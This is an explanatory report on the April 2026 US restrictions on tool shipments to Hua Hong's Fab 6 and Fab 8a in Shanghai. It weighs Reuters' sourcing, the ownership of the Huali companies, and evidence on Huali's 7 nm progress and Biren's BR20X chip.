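# The two Hua Hong fabs targeted by the April 2026 US tool restrictions

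## Hua Hong, chipmaking and the April 2026 letters

In April 2026 the United States Department of Commerce told several suppliers of chipmaking equipment to stop certain shipments to two fabs (chip factories) of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. One is Fab 6, a working plant in Shanghai. The other, called 8a, is not listed on the company's website and is probably still under construction. US officials believe that the two plants may make China's most sophisticated chips, the kind that AI processors need. The order's effect on China's output of such processors depends mainly on how quickly Hua Hong can replace the American tools with Chinese or other foreign ones. A new production line could stall if that takes years, but if it takes only months, the main effect may be lost sales for the American firms.

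### The Reuters story of 28 April

Almost everything public about the order comes from one Reuters story, which The Standard in Hong Kong also ran. On Tuesday 28 April 2026, Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had sent letters the week before to at least a handful of companies, restricting shipments of tools and other materials to the two Hua Hong facilities. Her sources believed that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were among the recipients. Lam and Applied build machines that deposit and etch the thin layers of a chip, and KLA builds machines that inspect and measure the result. The department used "is-informed" letters, which let its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), impose a licence requirement on the recipient without first publishing a rule.

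Freifeld's account of the letters rests on two unnamed people. They were definite that letters had gone out but less definite about who had received them. No letter is public, so the exact date, the list of restricted items and any exceptions remain unknown. A Commerce Department spokesperson declined to comment. Hua Hong, Lam, Applied Materials, KLA, SMIC (China's largest chipmaker) and Huawei (which designs China's best-known AI processors) did not immediately respond to Reuters.

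Freifeld's sources also told her that the department wanted to prevent shipments to Huali, the Hua Hong business that makes chips to other companies' designs. This fits poorly with the other details. Huali runs an older plant, Fab 5, as well as Fab 6, so a ban on supplying Huali would cover more than a ban on shipping to two addresses.

The next day, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, published a brief, *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), which states as fact that Lam, Applied Materials and KLA received letters. But FDD was relying on the Reuters story, whose sources only believed that the three companies had received them. The brief reasonably cautioned that it was unclear whether other American manufacturers had received letters or whether the ban covered more Hua Hong plants.

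In its report for the quarter that ended on 31 March 2026, KLA described the risks that US export controls pose to its business, covering the rules from October 2022 onward, but did not mention Hua Hong or an April letter. This omission is weak evidence about the letters, because KLA was describing published rules and also warned in general terms that the Commerce Department might add restrictions on particular users.

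Investors took the story seriously. Lam's shares closed down 3.1% that Tuesday, KLA's 4.7% and Applied Materials' 5.8%. China had supplied 24.3% of KLA's revenue in the March quarter. The traders who sold had no better information than other readers of the Reuters story. The letters very probably exist, since the story is specific and the department chose not to deny it, but the list of recipients is less certain.

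### China's response

On 29 April, Reuters asked China's foreign ministry about the story. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on April 29, 2026* (2026), spokesman Lin Jian said that China had more than once made clear its "principled position on U.S. export of chips to China" and that he hoped the US would "take concrete actions to keep the global supply chains stable and unimpeded". He spoke about chips, although the question was about equipment. He did not confirm or dispute the report, and he made no threats.

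That was mild compared with Lin's other remarks at the briefing. Minutes earlier, Lin had called a US-led statement on the Panama Canal "completely unfounded" and called on Washington to end its blockade of Cuba immediately. China's commerce ministry also used stronger language about export controls that spring. On 25 April it warned that bills before the US House of Representatives, including the MATCH Act on chipmaking hardware, would seriously undermine the international economic order, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026). In June, after another US move to close "regulatory loopholes" in the chip rules, a ministry spokesperson accused Washington of repeated abuse and told it to correct its "wrong practices", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor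 industrial, supply* (2026).

The restraint may reflect the timing of the letters, since President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. Freifeld noted that the letters could raise tension before the visit. The meeting went ahead, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) later described signs of warming ties. Alternatively, Lin may have had little to say because the US government had not announced the measure. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. By August the two governments were again imposing restrictions on each other. China announced controls on drone exports to the US and a ban on dealings with six American entities, in response to newer US measures that included a ban on imports of Chinese drones.

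### How a fab makes chips, and why AI needs dense ones

Chips are made on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that measure 300 mm across in modern fabs. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material, project a circuit pattern onto it, etch that pattern into the layer below, deposit fresh material and begin again. An advanced chip needs dozens of patterned layers and many hundreds of steps, which take months. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical rectangles, called dies, which a saw cuts apart into individual chips. The usual measure of a fab's size is the number of wafers it can process in a month.

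Not every die works. The share that does is the yield, and it depends heavily on how big the die is. Defects such as a stray particle land more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model the yield is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $A$ is the area of the die and $D$ is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fab has 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre. A small die of 100 mm² then has a yield of about 82%, and a wafer with room for some 640 of them gives around 520 good chips. A die of 600 mm², which is a realistic size for an AI processor, has a yield of about 30%. Only about 90 fit on the wafer, and roughly 27 of those work. Same wafer, same fab, same cleanliness. This is also why inspection equipment matters so much to a new production line: chipmakers use machines like KLA's to find defects and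 trace them to the step that caused them, and until they do, the yield stays low.

The other common number is the node, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, which labels a generation of chipmaking. It once matched a real dimension on the chip, but the industry now uses it only as a name. Smaller numbers still mean denser circuits, and a 7 nm process fits several times as many transistors (the tiny switches that make up a circuit) into a square millimetre as a 28 nm process.

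That density matters a great deal for AI. Training or running a large model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, and a processor does this faster when it has more multiplying circuits working in parallel and memory close to them. The circuits and the memory both require transistors. A designer limited to 28 nm cannot just draw a bigger chip, because a standard lithography machine, which projects the chip's pattern, exposes at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) at a time, and the larger AI processors are already fairly close to that limit. AI chip companies do spread designs over several dies, but data then has to travel between the dies, which takes time and energy, and the fab has to process more wafers for the same amount of computing.

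Energy is the second reason. A smaller transistor generally uses less energy each time it switches, and data centre operators are limited by electricity and cooling as well as by the number of chips they can buy. "Need" is slightly too strong a word, because a 28 nm chip can run a neural network. But it would be a poor choice for a data centre that trains large models, since a company relying on such chips would need more silicon and more power to do the same work.

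TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), is at 2 nm, three generations ahead of 7 nm, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. But 7 nm is important in China because the better processes are mostly out of reach there. Most designers of AI chips own no fab, so a Chinese designer that loses access to TSMC has to find a foundry at home. Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, lost that access shortly after being put on a US trade blacklist in 2023, Reuters reported in March 2026.

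### SMIC and Hua Hong

Until now that has meant Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the largest foundry in China and the third largest in the world. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 90.8% of that came from customers in China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC makes its 7 nm chips with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, and in March analysts still described its yields as weak.

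Hua Hong, a state-owned group in Shanghai, is China's second-largest chipmaker and has mostly made older, simpler chips. The name covers several companies, and news reports do not always distinguish between them. The listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor, makes chips at 40 nm and older nodes. In September 2026 it completed a share issue to buy 97.5% of one of the Huali companies (Chen, 2026, *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*). According to FDD, neither Hua Hong nor Huali was under US trade sanctions when the letters went out.

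In March, Reuters cited four unnamed people as saying that Huali was preparing a 7 nm process at its Shanghai plant. This was the first report of a rival to SMIC, which the same story described as the only Chinese company able to make 7 nm chips. The sources spoke of an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, compared with the roughly 1.3 million a month that TSMC processes across all its nodes. Some coverage overstated Huali's progress, including heise online, which reported in its headline that production was starting.

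The description of SMIC probably still holds in December 2026, as there has been no clear public sign of a second Chinese company selling 7 nm chips in volume. The Chinese 7 nm products that outsiders have examined appear to come from SMIC. In *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, Lee (2026) reported in July that a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor found one of SMIC's 7 nm-class processes. The teardown also found that the circuits were denser than before but much less efficient than those of foreign rivals.

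News from Hua Hong's listed company would not necessarily reflect progress at Fab 6, because that company's own lines run at older nodes. *Hua Hong Grace eyes silicon photonics expansion* (Li, 2026) described its record third-quarter revenue and push into power-management chips and silicon photonics (chips that handle data as light). Huali could also move from trial wafers to commercial ones without announcing it. It did not respond to Reuters in March, and the target date Reuters' sources gave is only now arriving.

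A second supplier would matter because SMIC cannot meet demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that it could not supply enough Ascend AI processors. Other sources told Freifeld that Huawei had been working with Hua Hong and planned to move part of its AI chip production there from SMIC. This would raise China's total advanced chip output only if Hua Hong has a line that can take the orders and SMIC fills the freed capacity with other advanced work.

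## Identifying the two facilities: Fab 6 and Fab 8a

Fab 6 stands in the southern part of the Kangqiao industrial park in Pudong, on the eastern side of Shanghai. Work began there on 30 December 2016, and the first production machine arrived on 21 May 2018. *China Electronics News* (2018), a trade paper, covered the arrival and gave the plant's Chinese name, 华虹六厂 ("Hua Hong No. 6 factory"). It also named Shanghai Huali Integrated Circuit Manufacturing (Huali IC) as the company that was building the plant and would run it. Fab 8a, the other name in the Reuters story, is much harder to identify, and the filings that Hua Hong's listed company made in 2026 only narrow the possibilities.

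### What Hua Hong built at Kangqiao

Hua Hong budgeted 38.7 billion yuan (about $5.6 billion at the time) for Fab 6 and designed it to process 40,000 wafers a month. It planned to start production in 2018 with 10,000 wafers a month and reach full capacity by 2022, according to SHINE's *Huali's plant to make advanced chips*, a local news report on the groundbreaking. These plans are a better guide to the plant's size than to its output in 2026.

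The opening date is less exact. The building was ready for its first machine a month and a half early, so late 2018 is a reasonable estimate for the first wafers. But Exyte (2019), an engineering company that builds fabs, still described Huali as constructing its second 300 mm plant in press material from March 2019. Both can be right, because chipmakers usually start running wafers on a partly equipped line and keep adding machines for years.

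That first machine was an ASML NXT 1980Di, an immersion lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns through a film of water. China Electronics News described it as the most advanced of its kind on any mainland Chinese production line at the time, and said the plant would mainly make logic chips, the kind that compute. This set the plant apart from Hua Hong's factories for power chips and smart cards.

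Older reports that Hua Hong built Fab 6 for 28 to 14 nm are well supported. China Electronics News gave that range in 2018. An undated project page, Exyte's *Advanced Technology Facilities*, gives the same range for a fab in Shanghai with 130,000 m² of floor space, including 34,000 m² of cleanroom (the filtered space where the machines stand). Exyte does not number the fab but calls it Huali's first "greenfield" fab, meaning one built on empty land. This fits Fab 6, since the older Fab 5 occupies a rented building. Guotai Haitong's *华虹半导体有限公司发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易之独立财务顾问报告* (2026), a report by the financial adviser on a Hua Hong acquisition, lists the Fab 5 lease, which covers 91,563 m² in the Zhangjiang science park and runs from March 2010 to February 2030.

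It is unclear whether Fab 6 ever made 14 nm chips for customers. Exyte's 2019 material gave Huali's range as 55 to 28 nm. A company profile that the conference organiser ISES carried for an August 2025 event gave it as 65/55 to 28/22 nm, and Freifeld found 28/22 nm listed for Fab 6 on Huali's website in April 2026. Nearly eight years after the first machine arrived, Huali was still advertising nothing finer than 22 nm. The 14 nm process may have failed, or Huali may have chosen not to advertise one because the US restricts equipment sales to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The website is therefore weak evidence of what the plant can do, and it unsurprisingly does not mention the 7 nm development that Reuters reported there.

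### Who owns Fab 6

The name Huali covers more than one company. The business presents itself at trade events as HLMC, a single foundry with two Shanghai plants, Fab 5 and Fab 6, but the plants have different legal owners.

Shanghai Huali Microelectronics Corporation (Huali Micro) was founded in 2010 and runs the older plant, at 568 Gaosi Road. On 21 August 2025 it split in two, under terms set out in the audit that accompanied the acquisition, Da Hua's *上海华力微电子有限公司审计报告* (2026). Huali Micro kept the Gaosi Road fab and its staff, assets and debts. A new company, identified in the audit only as "Company A", took over Huali Micro's shareholdings in other companies and the businesses attached to them. Hua Hong Semiconductor, the group's listed company, also dated the split to August 2025 in a Hong Kong filing.

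The best evidence on where Fab 6 went is Hua Hong Semiconductor's correspondence with the Shanghai Stock Exchange. In April 2026 the exchange asked the company whether its parent, Hua Hong Group, would still control competing foundries once the listed company had bought Huali Micro. The company replied in May with *关于发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易申请的审核问询函回复* (2026), which lists fifteen other companies under the group and marks three as involved in foundry work: Company A, Huali IC and an unnamed "Company B". The company added that, apart from itself and Huali Micro, only Company A and the subsidiaries it controls do such work.

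Those two statements can both be true only if Huali IC and Company B are both subsidiaries of Company A. Huali IC owns and operates Fab 6, according to the 2018 newspaper report, and Company A controls Huali IC, by the deduction above. Hua Hong Group holds 63.54% of Company A, according to Guotai Haitong, and Shanghai's state-asset regulator controls the group. The evidence for the first two links is weaker than a property register would be, but Hua Hong Semiconductor also told the exchange that Company A's foundries work only at nodes below 40 nm and mainly make logic chips. Of the group's known plants, only Fab 6 fits that description.

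The split also makes reports about the US letters easy to misread. Freifeld and FDD both use "Huali Microelectronics" for the group's contract chipmaking business, much as the business itself does. The legal company of that name now has no subsidiaries and makes nothing finer than 40 nm. An order that named only Shanghai Huali Microelectronics Corporation would apply to the old plant but not to Fab 6.

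In practice the companies still work closely together. According to Da Hua, Huali Micro bought 290 million yuan of goods and 66 million yuan of services from Huali IC in 2025, and sold it 206 million yuan of goods. Huali Micro also rented a little cleanroom space to Huali IC. Company B paid Huali Micro 471 million yuan for technology development in 2024, and in February 2025 it began a ten-year lease of Huali Micro equipment. So Huali Micro does not necessarily use every machine on its books.

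### The group's fabs and their numbers

The reply to the exchange also includes a list of the listed company's own fabs, with the year each project began. Adding the two Huali plants gives this picture:

| Fab | Owner | Project began | Wafer size | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shanghai Huahong Grace | 1997 | 200 mm | 95 nm and older |
| 2 | Shanghai Huahong Grace | 2006 | 200 mm | 180 nm and older |
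| 3 | Shanghai Huahong Grace | 2000 | 200 mm | 90 nm and older |
| 5 | Huali Micro | 2010 (company founded) | 300 mm | 65/55 and 40 nm |
| 6 | Huali IC | 2016 | 300 mm | 28/22 nm listed; 28 to 14 nm designed |
| 7 | Hua Hong Wuxi | 2018 | 300 mm | 90 to 65/55 nm |
| 8a | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| 9 | Hua Hong Manufacturing | 2023 | 300 mm | 65/55 to 40 nm |

Shanghai Huahong Grace, Hua Hong Wuxi and Hua Hong Manufacturing all belong to the listed company, although outside investors own part of Hua Hong Wuxi. Matching Huali Micro to Fab 5 is a safe inference because Huali advertises two plants and the other is Fab 6.

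Most of the group's capacity is not directly relevant to AI processors. At the end of 2025 the listed company could process the equivalent of 216,000 wafers a month, and Huali Micro adds 38,000, all of it at 40 nm or older. Both ran slightly above their rated capacity that year. Fab 6, designed for 40,000 wafers a month, is the only plant in the table that Hua Hong is known to have built for processes finer than 40 nm.

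Hua Hong Semiconductor went further, arguing that a foundry settles a fab's node when it plans the project. It told the exchange that going below 40 nm takes simultaneous advances in deposition, etching and lithography, and that using an advanced line to make older chips is uneconomical. This is largely true, and Fab 2 is not going to make AI processors. But the company was trying to show that its plants do not compete with Company A's, so it had a reason to make the distinction between nodes as sharp as possible. A fab can also move to finer nodes within limits, as Huali is reportedly trying to do at Fab 6.

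The company's financial adviser and lawyers endorsed its reply after interviewing people at the group, the listed company and Company A, searching public information and obtaining a statement from the group. The reply is therefore good evidence of which company does what, but much weaker evidence of how advanced Company A's plants are, because "below 40 nm" covers both 28 nm and 7 nm.

### Where 8a might fit

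For 8a, Freifeld gave no location, owner, size or node, only that it was missing from Huali's website and believed to be under construction.

The group has seven known fabs, numbered 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, so 8a would be an eighth. It probably skipped 4 because the number sounds like the Chinese word for death, and many Chinese builders avoid it. Eight is considered lucky, so Hua Hong most likely reserved that number for a project it has not publicised. The "a" may mean the first phase or the first building of a larger site.

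Fab 8's number does not reliably date the project. Fab 7 began in 2018 and Fab 9 in 2023, so Hua Hong would have planned Fab 8 between those years if it numbered its fabs in order. But Fab 3 is six years older than Fab 2, partly because today's Shanghai Huahong Grace came out of a merger of two chipmakers. Hua Hong could also have assigned a number in 2020, for example, and started the building only in 2025.

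Fab 8a probably does not belong to the listed company, Hua Hong Semiconductor. The company's list of its fabs goes straight from 7 to 9, although it might have left out an unfinished one. If US officials are right that 8a may make advanced chips, the division of work that Hua Hong Semiconductor described to the exchange would put the fab under Company A, but outsiders cannot check the officials' claim.

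Company B may own Fab 8a, but no address or fab number connects the two. Company B is in the business of making chips, bought technology in 2024 and leased equipment in 2025. It is also one of only two companies whose names the listed company withheld from its list of fifteen. These facts could describe a company preparing a new fab, but they could also describe a research venture or a small pilot line, perhaps inside an existing building, so they don't establish that Company B is the owner.

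There is also a trail of money, which earlier coverage of the letters did not follow. The acquisition documents give the shareholders' percentages in Huali Micro before the split but not its total registered capital (the amount that owners commit to a Chinese company) after 2019. The total can still be worked out. A Shanghai government-backed chip fund held 8.8 billion yuan of that capital in 2019. Its share fell to 30.98% in November 2023 and 15.72% in April 2025 as other investors put in money. If the fund's own holding did not change, the total after the second round was

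$$\frac{8.8}{0.1572} \approx 56 \text{ billion yuan}$$

compared with about 28.4 billion before it. Shanghai Huahong Grace's holding of 1.4 billion yuan, which shrank to 2.50%, gives the same answer, so the assumption looks sound.

Investors therefore committed about 27.6 billion yuan (nearly $4 billion) of new capital in April 2025. By the same calculation, around 20 billion came from Hua Hong Group, 4.5 billion from another Shanghai state-backed fund and 2.8 billion from the second phase of China's national chip fund. When Huali Micro split four months later, it kept 2 billion yuan of registered capital, and the other 54 billion or so went to Company A.

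The new money equals about seven-tenths of Fab 6's original budget, a large sum for a business with no plans for major construction or re-equipping. It could equally be for a new fab at 8a, new machines for Fab 6, Company B, or paying down debt. Registered capital is also a commitment that owners can pay in over several years. The sums show that Company A has the backing for a project on this scale, but not where the project would be.

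Chinese local records, such as a land grant, an environmental assessment or a construction tender, would be better evidence because they could tie the name "Fab 8a" to an address and a legal owner. No one has yet made that match. The plant probably exists, but the name reached the public through unnamed sources.

Although FDD wrote of "several facilities" where Reuters named two, its loose paraphrase is no evidence of a third plant.

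### The purchase of Huali Micro

The acquisition that produced these filings concerns older manufacturing processes, not the 7 nm effort. When the listed company joined the Shanghai market, Hua Hong Group promised to end the competition between that company and its sibling Huali Micro, which both made chips at 65/55 and 40 nm. In August 2025 the listed company moved to buy Huali Micro. Caixin's *China's No. 2 Chip Foundry to Absorb Chipmaking Sibling in State-Backed Consolidation* (2025) described the deal as part of Beijing's drive to consolidate the chip industry.

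The split took effect on 21 August. When the listed company's board approved the plan to buy Huali Micro eight days later, the shareholdings, almost certainly including Huali IC and with it Fab 6, had already moved to Company A. The listed company was therefore buying a 40 nm foundry after the group had removed its advanced business.

Hua Hong Semiconductor agreed to buy 97.5% of Huali Micro for 8.27 billion yuan, paid entirely in new shares. It already held the other 2.5% through Shanghai Huahong Grace. In May 2026 the deal still needed the stock exchange's approval and registration with the national securities regulator, according to the summary of the company's deal report, *发行股份购买资产并募集配套资金暨关联交易报告书摘要* (2026). The deal closed in September 2026.

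Alongside the purchase, the company planned to raise up to 7.56 billion yuan in cash by selling shares to no more than 35 investors. A reader who saw that figure in May, weeks after the US letters, could easily have taken it for money to build a 7 nm line. The company gave these uses for it:

| Use | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Technical upgrades at Huali Micro | 3.29 |
| Specialty processes at Huali Micro | 0.56 |
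| Working capital, debt repayment and fees | 3.70 |

Specialty processes are used to make chips such as image sensors, display drivers and embedded memory, where finer circuits are not the main aim. The 3.29 billion yuan upgrade at Huali Micro can also be explained without a secret project, because much of the plant and equipment is old and the line is full. According to Guotai Haitong, the plant and equipment cost 15.4 billion yuan and had a book value of only 1.5 billion at the end of 2025.

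The 3.70 billion yuan is harder to trace because a company can use working capital for almost anything, and it could free other money for other purposes. But Company A is outside the listed company, and a large payment to it would be a related-party transaction of the kind the exchange examines. Huali Micro also had 4.4 billion yuan of liabilities at the end of 2025. There is no good reason to count any of the 7.56 billion yuan as funding for 7 nm production at Fab 6.

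Two financial links between the old and new businesses remained after the split. Each shareholder of Huali Micro received the same percentage of Company A as it held in Huali Micro, so Shanghai Huahong Grace, and through it the listed company, received 2.5% of the business that probably controls Fab 6. Huali Micro and Company A also remain jointly liable for debts from before the split. Investors in the listed company therefore have a small exposure to any effect of the US restrictions on Fab 6, even though none of the fabs the company runs is on the reported list.

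By August 2026 the listed company had changed its Chinese name, and its results for the first half of the year appear as Hua Hong Grace's *2026 年半年度报告* (2026). In the May filings, the same short name, 华虹宏力, meant the subsidiary that owns Fabs 1, 2 and 3. Anyone tracing a machine or a contract through these documents has to check the date to know which company the name refers to.

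## Weighing the evidence that the fabs will make advanced chips

Huali is probably developing a 7 nm process at Fab 6, and the plant may have produced its first working AI processors in 2026. No public evidence shows that it had reached volume production by early December. There is much less evidence about 8a, little more than the reported belief of US officials.

### The Reuters reports

The case begins with Fanny Potkin's story for Reuters on 16 March 2026. Freifeld's story six weeks later added two more claims. The number of people behind each claim varies a good deal:

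| Claim | Reuters' sources | Place named |
|---|---|---|
| Huali is preparing a 7 nm process | Four people (March) | Huali's "plant in Shanghai" |
| Huawei is collaborating on it | Three of the four (March) | None |
| Research began in 2025 with support from Chinese toolmakers, including SiCarrier | One "separate source" (March) | Fab 6 |
| Huali plans a first, small production capacity by the end of 2026 | Two people (March) | None |
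| Biren is using the 7 nm line for a tape-out | One person (March) | None |
| Huawei intends to shift some of its AI processor orders away from SMIC and give them to Hua Hong | "Other sources", number not given (April) | None |
| US officials believe two facilities may make China's most sophisticated chips | Two people (April) | Fab 6 and 8a |

Only one person in the March story placed the 7 nm research in Fab 6. The other four spoke of Huali's plant in Shanghai, and Huali has two plants there. The person who named Fab 6 is very likely right, because the other plant, Fab 5, makes chips at 40 nm and older. Still, the link between the research and the building the US later targeted is weaker than it would be if all five people had named Fab 6.

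SiCarrier, a Chinese chip equipment maker backed by Huawei, tested its machines at a facility in Shenzhen in 2025 and supported the research at Fab 6, according to the same source. "Support" could mean anything from a few engineers and one trial tool to a row of installed machines. Potkin could not determine which major equipment suppliers were involved, so SiCarrier's role does not show that the line runs on Chinese tools.

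She also could not establish how Hua Hong had achieved the capability or how efficient its manufacturing was. The lack of information about efficiency matters more, because without a yield figure, the claim that a company has developed technology that "can be used" for AI chips could mean anything from a few working samples to a commercial production line.

On the first gap, heise online called it plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's 7 nm process. This was a sensible guess. Huawei is SMIC's customer for such chips and reportedly Hua Hong's partner, so it could have passed some of the know-how to Hua Hong. The two foundries also set up a joint platform for buying materials in May 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Hua Hong Semiconductor*, a list of the Taiwanese trade paper's stories.

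Potkin's March story misleadingly mentioned the listed company's plan to raise 7.56 billion yuan alongside the 7 nm work. That money is for the older Huali Micro business and general corporate purposes. Hua Hong Grace has now raised it by selling 59 million shares at 128.06 yuan each, according to the company's listing notice of 4 December 2026. The error does not discredit the rest of the story, but it shows how easily people can misread the group's structure.

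### How independent the reports are

Many outlets reported the 7 nm claim in 2026, but most were repeating Reuters. The two Reuters stories are not fully independent either, because Potkin contributed reporting to Freifeld's. The people who told Reuters in April about Huawei's plan to shift production may be the same people who told it in March about Huawei's collaboration.

The best corroboration predates both stories. In February, Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* cited three people as saying that Hua Hong had joined SMIC's efforts to make advanced chips, after central and local governments demanded that the country's main chipmakers help raise production. One of them said that Huawei had given Hua Hong some technical support. This matches the Reuters account in two important respects and came from a different newsroom, though the same insiders could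 have spoken to both. The article did not name a fab or a specific node for Hua Hong. It also attributed the work to the listed company, almost certainly because the reporters were using the name loosely.

The officials' belief is harder to weigh because it reached the public second-hand, through two people who described the letters, and neither Freifeld nor the Commerce Department explained its basis. The letters went out about five weeks after the March story. If officials were relying on that story, their belief adds no new evidence. But the department can ask American toolmakers what a customer has ordered and for which building, and it can draw on intelligence. Experts can infer a lot about a fab's purpose from the machines ordered for it. The belief deserves some weight, particularly because acting on it was expected to cost American companies sales, but it is not independent confirmation.

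### From a working process to volume production

Much of the confusion about Hua Hong's progress comes from treating several stages of chipmaking as one.

To develop a new process, engineers run test wafers carrying simple structures, usually blocks of memory cells, and adjust hundreds of steps until the transistors behave as intended. The fab then has a working process, though it may produce only a few wafers a month, with a very low yield. Next, the fab gives chip designers a design kit, a set of files describing what the process can print and how its transistors perform.

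At tape-out, a designer sends the finished design to the fab. A mask shop makes the masks, the stencils through which the lithography machine projects each layer, and the fab runs a small batch of wafers. Making the masks and wafers commonly takes three months or more for an advanced chip. The designer then tests the first samples and often finds mistakes that require a second attempt. In test production, which follows, the fab makes small batches for customers to try while its engineers look for defects. In volume production, the fab makes wafers month after month at a commercially acceptable yield.

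A tape-out can succeed on a line that is nowhere near ready for business. Take the simple yield formula, $Y = e^{-AD}$, and a 600 mm² AI processor, of which about 90 fit on a wafer. Suppose an immature line has one fatal defect per square centimetre. The expected number of good chips from a standard batch of 25 wafers is then

$$25 \times 90 \times e^{-6 \times 1} \approx 6$$

Six working chips are enough to test a design and announce that it works. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, the same batch would yield about 680. Designers can sell more chips than this formula implies by switching off the faulty parts of some, but there would still be a gap between the two lines.

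The Chinese word for tape-out, 流片, adds to the confusion. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (Zheng, 2026), an article for the Economic Observer, explains it in brackets as "trial production". A source who used the word in that sense could have meant the hand-over of a design or the first wafers. This may be why the March Reuters story carried the subheading "Test production underway" although the text beneath it described research, a tape-out by one customer and a plan for later capacity. On that evidence, Fab 6 was at the tape-out stage in March, with a process good enough to try a customer's design.

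### The missing 14 nm generation

Huali's history is a reason for caution. Hua Hong planned for Fab 6 to reach 14 nm, but Huali's public catalogue stops at 22 nm, so the plant may have missed that goal.

The gap is also technical. At 28 and 22 nm, foundries usually build flat transistors. At about 14 nm and below, they use FinFETs, in which the channel that carries the current stands up from the wafer like a fin. A foundry has to learn to etch rows of tall, thin fins of nearly identical shape, and much of the later work depends on getting this right. SMIC began selling 14 nm chips in 2019, about three years before outsiders found a 7 nm chip it had made. Huali has no publicly known FinFET product.

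The 7 nm report is still plausible. Huali may have first developed a 14 nm process that it did not advertise. Help from Huawei, and perhaps a recipe that already worked at SMIC, would also save years of trial and error. But Huali would still have to tune a copied recipe to its own machines, and it has no visible record of selling FinFET chips, so slow progress and low yields would not be surprising.

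### Biren's next chip

The most useful evidence from the rest of 2026 concerns Biren, the only customer anyone has linked by name to a tape-out on the 7 nm line. Biren is developing a new AI processor called the BR20X. Its progress can be tracked through successive announcements, but Biren has not said which foundry makes it.

After analysts visited Biren's management in April, Zhang and Guo (2026) reported in *半导体:从比伦科技参观中汲取的启示*, a 24 April note for the investment bank CMB International, that the BR20X was still in physical design and verification for tape-out. This appears to conflict with the Reuters source who said in March that Biren was already using Huali's line for a tape-out. The source may have meant a test chip or one of Biren's older designs adapted to the new process, or may have counted the preparations as part of the tape-out. In any of these cases, the March claim does not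 show that Huali had produced a working BR20X.

By August, Biren Technology was preparing for production. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) stated that the next-generation product was on track and that the company had "secured ample capacity" from its suppliers. Biren's prepayments for inventories and services had more than tripled in six months, to 1.53 billion yuan. That figure doesn't show how much was for the new product, because it covers several kinds of purchase and Biren's existing products were also selling fast. Revenue had risen to 1.24 billion yuan from 59 million a year earlier.

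On 8 October, Biren announced that the BR20X had powered on and passed its start-up tests, with customer samples and mass production to follow within the next few quarters, according to Eastmoney's *壁仞科技新一代产品BR20X成功点亮 客户送样及商业化量产在即* (2026). If the wafers took three months, the tape-out probably took place between late April and July. Seven weeks after the announcement, a Biren representative said that the chip was ahead of schedule, that its measured performance had reached the level of Nvidia's H200 and that several customers had samples, according to Sina Tech's *壁仞科技回应股价下挫：旗舰BR20X进度超预期，已向多个客户送测* (2026). Biren's shares had fallen by almost a quarter the day before, so it had an incentive to sound confident, but customers could easily expose a false claim about samples.

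A foundry has therefore made working BR20X chips, and it is almost certainly Chinese. Biren has been on the US blacklist since 2023 and buys chip manufacturing and packaging from domestic suppliers, as Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reported in November. The only realistic candidates are SMIC and Huali.

The one direct argument for Huali comes from the investment research firm Dolphin Research, which wrote in June that Hua Hong's 7 nm line was still ramping up, with low yield and poor efficiency, and that yield on the new line was the main bottleneck for the BR20X. The analysis, which appeared in Huxiu's *壁仞科技港股上市首日飙涨82%，国产GPU赛道价值重估* (2026), also described Hua Hong Semiconductor as a Biren shareholder and said Biren was preparing a plan to use two production lines. If this is right, Fab 6 had produced working AI processors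 by October. But Dolphin did not explain how it knew the state of the line, and it could have based this part of its account on the Reuters story and general knowledge of how new processes behave.

It is just as easy to argue that SMIC made the BR20X samples. Biren's current product, the BR166, entered mass production in August 2025, according to Zhang and Guo. Huali had only begun its 7 nm research that year, so another Chinese foundry must have been making the BR166, and SMIC is the obvious candidate. A designer with a working supplier would normally keep its most important new chip there and try a second foundry with something less urgent. But capacity at SMIC is scarce. Nikkei Asia's sources said that governments help decide which designers receive it and that Huawei is first in line, so Biren may not have been able to choose. On balance, the evidence slightly favours Huali having made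 at least some BR20X samples, but not strongly enough to support firm conclusions.

### Teardowns, Huawei and the stock market

In a teardown, engineers open a finished chip and examine it under an electron microscope, which can reveal who made it. The best teardown of 2026 came from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Published in June, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) identified the SMIC process used to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor as N+3, the third generation of SMIC's 7 nm technology, and measured its finest wires at a spacing of 32.5 nm.

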